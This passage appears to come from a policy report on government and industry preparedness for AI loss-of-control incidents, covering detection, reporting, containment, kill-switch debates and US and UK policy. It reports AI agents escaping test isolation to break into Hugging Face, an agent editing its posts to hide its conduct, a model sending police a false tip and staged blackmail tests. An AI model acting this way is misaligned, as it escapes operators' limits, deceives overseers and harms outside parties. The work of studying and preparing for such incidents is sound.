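The last term can't be negative, so a suspension is always at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together. Likewise, adding an event to any story can lower the story's probability but never raise it.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Ministers are often in the same position, because they hear a detailed scenario from an adviser and seldom see a plainer version to compare it with.

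The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a reason. Tversky and Kahneman think people more naturally judge how likely an effect would be if its cause happened than how likely both are to happen. The forecasters seem to have given higher estimates because they thought a suspension would be fairly likely if Russia invaded Poland. They made the same error about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving it a 0.22% chance by itself and a 0.36% chance together with a dramatic rise in prices.

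Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the Istanbul experiment to predictions about technology in his essay *Burdensome Details*, warning that futurists might win people over with detailed histories of the future. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, and his warning applies equally to stories about AI. Suppose a story of catastrophe has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all five is only 33%. The same calculation applies to a five-step story in which everything turns out well.

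Scenarios can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman note that scenarios bias people towards outcomes produced by a sequence of likely steps, over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose there are 20 dull ways for a company to lose control of an AI agent, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A planner who considers them one at a time might dismiss them all, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 18%. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust any particular plot about AI, but it isn't evidence that loss of control is unlikely.

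### What a film about AI leaves out

Films usually need a villain, something to show on screen and a clear moment when the trouble starts. In a 2018 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found that stories about AI tend to give it a human-like body and exaggerate both hopes and fears. It worried that such stories could steer public debate away from more pressing questions.

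Some of these images are now common among the public. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a representative survey of the British public in which 25% of people thought AI meant robots, though it did not test whether they got this idea from films. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, and people's existing views may affect which films they watch. The evidence about officials is weaker still and consists mostly of anecdotes, such as those about Reagan and Biden. Stories may also influence AI systems, since Anthropic has linked the blackmail in its staged tests to online stories about evil AI.

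The incidents of 2026 looked very different from a film. The agents had no bodies and were working on assigned tasks, and there was no obvious beginning. Unlike a film audience, Hugging Face did not know at first that a machine was responsible. An emergency plan that applied only when a machine openly attacked people would not have taken effect at any point.

Slowly growing dependence on an AI, like that of the lender's staff, is even harder to film, and a planner who got all his ideas from films would probably not think of it.

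### Is "that sounds like a film" a good objection?

Screenwriters choose plots that are exciting, so a plot's appearance in a film is very weak evidence for or against its being likely. McCallum only declined to forecast "Hollywood movie scenarios", but some people go further and dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film. Members of Congress smiled at Reagan's question, though the weakness he asked about was real. NORAD's planners dropped their airliner exercise partly because it seemed unrealistic.

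A sensible version of the objection is that a film should not be the only reason to plan for something. Planners can check this by setting the film aside and asking what evidence is left. Without *WarGames*, they would still have had Ware's paper and the NSA's own experience of intercepting other countries' communications. The records of July 2026 are evidence of AI agents getting round their restrictions, but there is almost no evidence of a machine that hates humanity.

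### Four tests for a useful scenario

The intelligence method that the 9/11 Commission described suggests how to turn a story into something planners can use. For example, a story in which AI cuts off a city's water might suit a film, but officials could not do much with it until it passed four tests.

A scenario needs a stated cause to help planners. "The AI turns against us" doesn't have one, so nobody knows how to prevent it. Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to run its pumps as cheaply as possible and lets it change the settings on their alarms. The agent finds that it can save money by making the alarms less sensitive, since each alarm leads to an expensive repair. The company can prevent this by no longer letting the agent change those settings.

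A scenario also needs early signs and someone who would see them. In this case, alarm settings might change at night without a work order, or engineers might notice that call-outs had fallen even though the pumps were getting older. If the engineers see the call-outs and a contractor sees the settings, planners have to decide who will combine the two observations.

Someone in the scenario must then have to make a decision with too little information and not much time. An engineer might discover the changes at 3 am during a hard frost. She can disconnect the agent, but nobody on the night shift has run the pumps by hand in two years. She has to work out whether she has the authority to disconnect it and whom to call. Clarke's exercise with the private jet did well on this test because it revealed that the Pentagon had no mechanism for getting the president's instructions, though that discovery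 was useful only if somebody then set one up.

Finally, there should be a version in which nothing dramatic happens, without the frost or the night-time discovery. The alarms stay too quiet for eight months, a few pumps wear out early, and the company blames the manufacturer. The agent changes the settings in both versions, and that change must be at least as likely as the change followed by a disaster. The planners should ask who would have noticed the changes in the version without a disaster. If nobody would have, the company should start checking its alarm settings.

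## What would a plan for loss of control contain?

An engineer who catches an AI agent tampering with her company's pumps at 3 am needs to know whom to call, and the person who answers needs to know what to do. In July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND's European branch examined how ready governments and AI companies were for this kind of emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. A full plan would cover all three, along with recovery and reporting soon after detection.

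### Detection

Developers are usually best placed to detect an AI agent that has escaped human control, because they hold the records of what it did. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, with only limited checks by independent evaluators. They also warned that a model may behave differently in tests than in use, and that people can alter an open model with little oversight.

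This arrangement worked badly in 2026. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did not at first notice their models trying to break out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after a dispute with its chief executive, told the paper that the companies were moving so fast that they were "not taking the time to do things well". Haste may explain why OpenAI ran its tests without switching on its monitoring software. But AISI also had nobody watching its test, even though it has no products to rush to market.

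A plan could require someone to watch whenever a company or government body tests a capable agent with reduced safeguards. An outsider may notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did, so the plan should also give outsiders a phone number that somebody answers at night.

None of this would catch passive loss of control, because nothing unusual happens on a network when a lender's staff stop reading loan applications. A financial regulator could look at how often the staff overrule the AI. If they accepted 9,998 of its last 10,000 recommendations, either the AI is excellent or nobody is checking. The regulator could find out which by planting some applications with obvious errors.

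### Reporting

Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report AI risks and incidents, and that they protect employees who report them when a company won't. California, New York and the European Union already require incident reports, but The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, warns that "reporting is not response". Britain had no AI-specific legislation at the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

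How well such a law works depends a lot on when its deadline starts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a two-week deadline. But the model had sent the tip 72 days before that. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company look for such incidents.

The law also has to define what counts as an incident. The internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 was the best early warning of the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule limited to actual harm would not have covered it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. AI companies might be more willing to share embarrassing near misses under a similar arrangement.

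### Escalation

Someone then has to decide how serious the incident is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in AI companies' published safety frameworks. A fixed threshold might have stopped OpenAI's on-call staff from dismissing the 27 June alert.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the research organisation Apollo Research, sorts loss of control into three degrees by severity and duration. The mildest is a "deviation", such as an agent that breaks into another company's servers before engineers stop it. "Bounded" loss of control is much more harmful, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent. On this scale, the incidents of July 2026 look like deviations.

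Who should be in charge seems to depend on the degree of loss of control. The company running the agent can handle most deviations, as long as it tells the authorities. If agents disrupted hospitals and banks for weeks, ministers would have to take over, because no company can decide whether a hospital or a bank gets help first. In a strict loss of control, ministers would be trying to keep the country running with no hope of removing the cause.

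When an incident begins, though, nobody knows which degree of loss of control they are dealing with, so people on duty need signs they can observe at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out graded warning levels that could serve this purpose. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several products. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

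These levels would have been awkward to apply in July, because they cover incidents in released products and the agents were still being tested. An official could rank AISI's incident low because it happened in a test, or high because an agent edited its old posts to look harmless, which suggests concealment.

A cruder trigger might work better. A plan could treat any agent that reaches an outside computer without permission as an incident, which would have caught OpenAI's agents in late May. This trigger would also produce many false alarms, so the first response should be small, such as pausing the test and making a phone call. Ministers would need to hear about it only if the pause failed. Even a government that already takes the danger seriously needs a rule like this. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according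 to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but a duty officer couldn't work out from the list alone when to report one.

### Containment

The engineers who run an agent are best placed to stop it, followed by the owners of the computers it has reached. In both July incidents, the engineers stopped the agent once they realized they had to. Somani and colleagues warn that this may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

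It helps if the person with authority to stop an agent doesn't have to prove first that it is dangerous. AISI stopped its test long before it had worked out everything its agents had done. It could do so because stopping a test disrupts little. A bank whose agents approve payments would hesitate for longer, so it should work out in advance how much money it would lose for each hour without them, and who may decide to accept that loss.

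### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

If an AI system had already spread around the world, governments would have only drastic options left. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three of them for RAND: a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. He chose options that one country could in principle use alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none of them reliable, and all three would be very hard to carry out and could cause catastrophic damage.

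A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a vast area. In 1962, an American test 250 miles above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. But the pulse would hit hospital equipment as well as servers running the AI, and nobody could be sure which machines would survive. A government that set off such a weapon above another country might also start a nuclear war.

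Disconnecting the whole internet could be practically impossible because it has so many cables and spare routes, according to 112.ua's summary of a Vox article about Vermeer's work. Disconnecting a single country is easier. In January 2011, Egypt's government took most of the country offline within hours by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect, and kept it offline for about five days. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached. It would also stop payments and deliveries, and make it harder for the people handling the emergency to talk to one another.

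A government that used one AI system to hunt another would give the second system the same opportunity to escape control that the first had exploited. The second system would need access to many computers and would have to act faster than people could check its work.

Because the last-resort options are so poor, most of the useful work has to happen earlier. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher argues that governments need to invest right away in reducing what an AI system could attack, in case regaining control proves impossible. That investment would also make attacks harder for ordinary hackers.

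### Recovery

Recovery starts with data that the intruder could not reach. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and wrecked the network of the shipping company Maersk. The company lost every connected copy of the records its network used to verify users and machines. It eventually found one intact copy in its Ghana office, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Maersk then rebuilt its network in about ten days. An offline backup, a copy kept on disconnected equipment, provides the same protection without depending on chance.

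Someone also has to decide when to switch the AI back on. OpenAI's tests resumed in July after a repair that had not fixed the cause, and the agents were soon back on the internet. Whoever approves a restart should have to see evidence that the cause has been fixed, and preferably should not be the person waiting for the test results.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as companies connect agents to complex systems. If he is right, organisations may get plenty of practice at recovering from them, and recovery will be more like routine maintenance than rebuilding after a war.

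### What happened when officials rehearsed

In spring 2025, RAND began a series of tabletop exercises called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 players in total. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Seventeen were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last session was made up entirely of officials.

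The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

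Every group got stuck on who was behind the attack. Players who suspected China regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Players dealt with this partly by looking for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

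They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, since an intruder might have taken over the software, but others worried about security and civil rights.

In one session, players realised that their plan relied on phones and networks that the agents had probably compromised. In two others, players argued over whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines. Supporters compared this to civil defence, while opponents feared that people would smash equipment the country would need for its recovery. Players in both sessions left the question unresolved but agreed that the government needed a plan for what to tell people.

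Smith and colleagues recorded what the players wanted, but that doesn't show that any of it would work. They plan to give later groups some of these things, such as a way to trace the attack quickly, and see whether those groups do better. The results would begin to show how much damage a plan prevents, which is the figure that most affects the break-even calculation. The scenario also resembles a film, and because the agents have no known motive, it tests decisions better than it tests prevention. Still, the players' confusion about who was attacking proved realistic, as Hugging Face found a year later.

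*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila developed for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a simulated crisis involving AI. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 edition of the international safety report, which gave them a firmer basis than an invented plot.

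Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report of October 2026 reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They expected a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, which could come from escaped agents or from a person misusing a model. Many industry insiders thought a major event would happen within 6 to 12 months.

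According to Axios, the executives focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because they wanted to shape the laws that would follow. They expected trouble from legislators who don't understand AI, from an economy that now relies on building AI infrastructure, and from the many open models that nobody can withdraw. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

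A company can reasonably prepare for angry politicians, but that won't get a hospital's computers working again. A government that relies on these companies in an emergency should ask to see the part of the plan that covers who will stop the agents.

### The argument over a British "kill switch"

If the company running an AI system refuses to stop it or can't be reached, a government may want to order a shutdown. In 2026, British politicians tried twice to create such a last-resort power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

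The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a version in May, in an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Before reopening, they would have to fix the problem and start monitoring for incidents. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, from John McDonnell on the left of Labour to the Conservative Desmond Swayne.

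Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued for the power in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reached critical national infrastructure, and said ministers would use it only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September, in the same week as Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction. It said in a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. It held companies responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to AISI's work and the bill's other protections. Officials said the government was still considering narrower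 measures for the most serious risks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is far more worried about AI than the government appears to be, but he agrees that a national switch would achieve little. He says in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligences built in the United States.

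Both replies are right that a British switch could stop AI development only in Britain, but they are less convincing about emergencies. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, hoped the power would prevent anyone from building superintelligence on British soil and also let the government act when somebody used British data centres to launch cyberattacks. Suppose an agent running in a data centre near Slough is attacking hospitals, and the customer who started it has vanished. Disconnecting the agent's servers would help those hospitals even if AI development continued in California.

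A power limited to data centres or services would be most useful where a company is willing to act but afraid of the legal risk. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer on its own judgement may be sued, and a minister's order would give it legal cover. Ministers could also protect the water supply by ordering a water company to disconnect an AI service from its pumps, even if the model kept running on servers abroad.

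But the power would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded, and it could not stop an agent running overseas. Using it could also do serious harm, since one data centre may serve thousands of organisations, including some that the shutdown is meant to protect. An order should therefore shut down as few machines as it takes to stop the attack. In the Slough example, that might be one customer's servers.

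Timing is a weakness of Sobel's version. If a data centre can go to the High Court before it complies, the agent keeps running in the meantime. If it can challenge the order only afterwards, a minister's mistaken order may already have caused damage. A compromise would be to let an order take effect at once but expire within a day or two unless a judge renewed it.

Ministers already have wide powers in a national emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including disruption to communications or to supplies of money and energy. These regulations can even allow property to be destroyed. However, officials would have to write them during the crisis, and Parliament would have to approve them within seven days. No government has used these powers, even during Covid. Clement-Jones complained that the security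 services and regulators have "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to force a shutdown, and the lack of speed is probably the main problem.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed emergency powers that are broader than a switch. They would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what the companies do and, only if necessary, restrict access to a model. In most emergencies the information might be more useful than the restriction. In early July, for example, OpenAI's own security team did not know what it was dealing with.

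In October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse. She complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate the clause, and worries that more regulation could delay British access to new models. Inspections could reveal a danger before an emergency, but they would not stop an agent that had already escaped.

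Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, raises another difficulty in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He supports the emergency power, but says Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology companies that they and their governments can already shut off services it needs. Boost would gain customers if Britain bought less from abroad, but he has a point. A hospital that can't work without an American AI service is in trouble if that service stops, whether the cause is a British minister, an American president or a software fault.

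### Which measures help against which danger?

Ministers choosing what to pay for first can compare the main measures by the dangers they address.

| Measure | Misuse | Passive loss of control | Active loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | Helps: other organisations can prepare for the same attack | Helps little: there may be no single incident to report | Helps: investigators can spot similar behaviour at several companies |
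| **Offline backups** | Help: victims can restore their data | Help little: they preserve data but not staff's skills | Help: an agent cannot reach disconnected copies |
| **Manual fallbacks** | Help: services continue while computers are down | Help most: staff stay able to judge the AI's work and replace it | Help: people can afford to disconnect the agent |
| **Shutdown authority** | Helps if the attacker uses computers within the country | Helps little: nobody sees an emergency, and services may depend on the AI | Helps early, before the agent has spread |
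| **Model testing** | Helps: shows what a model could do for criminals | Helps little: it examines the model, not the people who trust it | Helps, but models may recognise tests, and agents may escape from them |

Most of these measures do little about passive loss of control, because they depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. Manual fallbacks, or ways to run a service without the AI, are the exception, but they are also the easiest to neglect because practising them takes staff time every month and usually seems pointless.

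Aviation regulators have faced this problem too. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover from trouble, and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. A financial regulator could similarly require the lender's staff to decide one application in every fifty before seeing the AI's recommendation. The staff would stay in practice, and large disagreements with the AI would be worth investigating. The regulator would also learn whether anyone on the staff could decide an application without the AI.

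## How seriously do governments now treat loss of control?

Budgets and laws are better evidence of how seriously a government takes loss of control than its ministers' speeches, because most parts of an emergency plan need money, staff or a law. In the fourteen months after McCallum's "Hollywood" speech, governments set up new bodies, wrote guidance and proposed bills, but few governments forced an AI developer to do anything it had not already agreed to. The main exceptions were the European Union and California, whose laws predate the incidents of 2026.

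### Britain has more expertise than legal power

On 26 January 2026 a peer quoted McCallum's warning in the House of Lords and urged the government to talk to other countries about safety controls. The minister said that Britain already worked with many of them, and that the vast majority of AI "should be regulated at the point of use", according to the Hansard text published by Westminster Brief. Under this approach, the medical devices regulator checks an AI tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator checks one that approves loans. A Liberal Democrat peer pointed out that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the party had not even published a consultation. The minister declined to speculate about future legislation.

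Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for passive loss of control, because a financial regulator can visit a lender and ask who still reads the loan applications. It works badly when an agent escapes from its developer's own test, because the product has no users yet and no sector regulator is responsible for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than six months after the minister's answer. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

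The best available evidence of how seriously the government takes loss of control is its October amendment. If Parliament passes it, officials could inspect AI companies and order tests of their models, even before anyone uses them, which would be a real change from the January policy. In early December the amendment was still a proposal. For now, AISI can test unreleased models only if developers choose to share them.

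Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go much further. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel introduced it in September. According to Mondaq (2026), it would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build such a system.

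This definition cleverly describes a system by its ability to escape control, so nobody has to settle what intelligence is or measure how much of it a machine has. But a regulator would have to establish that ability before the system used it, and tests can measure only parts of it, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The proposal is also a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support. The government has already refused the much milder power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

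On 30 November, the day he read AISI's letter to MPs, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. This matters because no department is clearly responsible for loss of control. A committee under the prime minister can decide which one is and settle disputes about money, though it has no power over companies.

The government also promised £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to 10 Downing Street. Downing Street gave no breakdown. Most of the list concerns cyberattacks, so not all of the £700 million is spending on loss of control, although better-defended hospitals would also be harder for an escaped agent to attack.

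The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass, has a similar bias. It would toughen the rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent that had escaped human control. The government's description of the bill includes no such duty for the company that lost control of the agent, which may have known about the break-in first.

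### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's most ambitious proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign it at their summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the chair. The compact would have four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

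The first guardrail, listed before the one about misuse, is a plain statement of the loss-of-control problem. However, G20 leaders' agreements are political promises, not treaties, and every member has to accept the text. President Trump rejects the premise, writing in a September post that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). A text that he and the Chinese government could both sign may be too vague to change what any company does.

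The Bletchley declaration of 2023 was vague and bound nobody, but its phrase "unintended issues of control" reappeared the following year in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which does bind companies. Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two largest AI powers, have also discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

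### The American order of June

The United States matters most here because American companies built the models in all the July incidents. Trump signed his main order on AI security a month before those incidents. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical draft in May, but it cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

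The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, is about hacking. It directs the NSA to decide which models are advanced enough in their cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

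The order never mentions AI systems that evade their operators. Its criminal section directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. A test for cyber ability is somewhat relevant to loss of control, since an agent that can't hack is easier to contain. But officials would not have learned from such a test whether OpenAI had isolated its own test properly.

A memorandum issued the same month comes closer to addressing loss of control, though only for the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the department's rules on autonomous weapons and requires him to review them every year. The aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Officials must follow this instruction, whereas the scheme for companies is voluntary. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious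 AI Governance*, reads the two June documents as a turn towards caution. That is a fair reading compared with the administration's first year, but both are also meant to speed up the government's use of AI.

### The task force and the accord

Pressure on Trump grew after the July incidents. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

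On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a safety accord with the chief executives of AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the team, and an independent board committee oversees all of them. The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which would cover what happened to Hugging Face.

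The accord doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, so each company can choose its own. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies met the deadlines.

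Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who helps to lead the administration's AI task force, thinks audits and reports to the board have more force than critics assume. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he and other officials expect them to have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor warns the board of a listed company that its agents can reach the internet, and the company tells investors that all is well, shareholders may indeed sue. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so it would have done little for Hugging Face and would do little for a hospital.

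The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which set a 120-day deadline, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, though the work could continue for longer or pass to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

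One part of the White House's work that bears on loss of control is a report it commissioned from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House calls AI takeover a hoax, yet it put control on the same list as biosecurity. The report's independence is open to question because Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft order as something for doomers, leads the council that will write the report.

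The other is a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Curi counts Michael among the officials most wary of regulation.

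The charter calls for plans to respond to threats from AI, a better government response "under existing authorities", and the prevention of overregulation. So the government may well end up with contingency plans, but it is unlikely to gain new powers to carry them out unless Congress grants them.

### What counts as a "control incident"?

The most useful American document on loss of control is a little-known set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

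Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the guidance's central definition. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider tricking the agent. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.

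Hoefer's example is the Anthropic model that sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice page failed to load. The department processed none of them. A rule about cyberattacks would not have covered the case, because nobody had hacked anything.

OpenAI's July incident easily fits the definition because the agents got around the isolation meant to confine them. AISI's incident is harder to classify because its agents arguably broke no limit their operator had set. The case of the lender whose staff stop checking its AI falls outside the definition because that AI only follows its instructions. The guidance covers only active loss of control during training and testing.

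The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable risk of a control incident. OpenAI's discovery in late May that agents had reached the internet would have been at least a near miss, and may already have been an incident. Under the guidance, developers should find the root cause and strengthen controls before an agent resumes work.

It is less certain that companies will report candidly. As Hoefer points out, a good report includes what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help somebody suing the company. Under a voluntary scheme without legal protection for those who report, companies would be handing evidence to their opponents, so some will decide that an incident wasn't "significant".

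### Is it riskier to come second?

The administration relies on companies because it judges falling behind to be the greater danger. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks carried by Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. He added that falling behind increases risks "particularly from our adversaries", and that a leading country is better able to deal with them.

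For misuse, this is a decent argument, because a lead gives American defenders more of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. An attacker with a six-month lead would have the advantage instead.

The argument for keeping a lead over China is much weaker for loss of control, because the danger begins with the companies that build and test a model first, and in 2026 those companies were American. The lead did not protect Hugging Face. Clayton could reply that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that it is better for a country that publishes its mistakes to build them first. That depends on the leader using its advantage to be careful. Trump says that America has "a very big lead", as The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports. If he is right, American companies could use a few weeks of that lead to check their test environments and still be ahead.

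Kupor also argues that a law based on today's knowledge would soon be out of date. Early emergency plans run the same risk, but some duties would stay relevant for longer. A law requiring developers to report an escape, for example, would not need rewriting every time the models improved.

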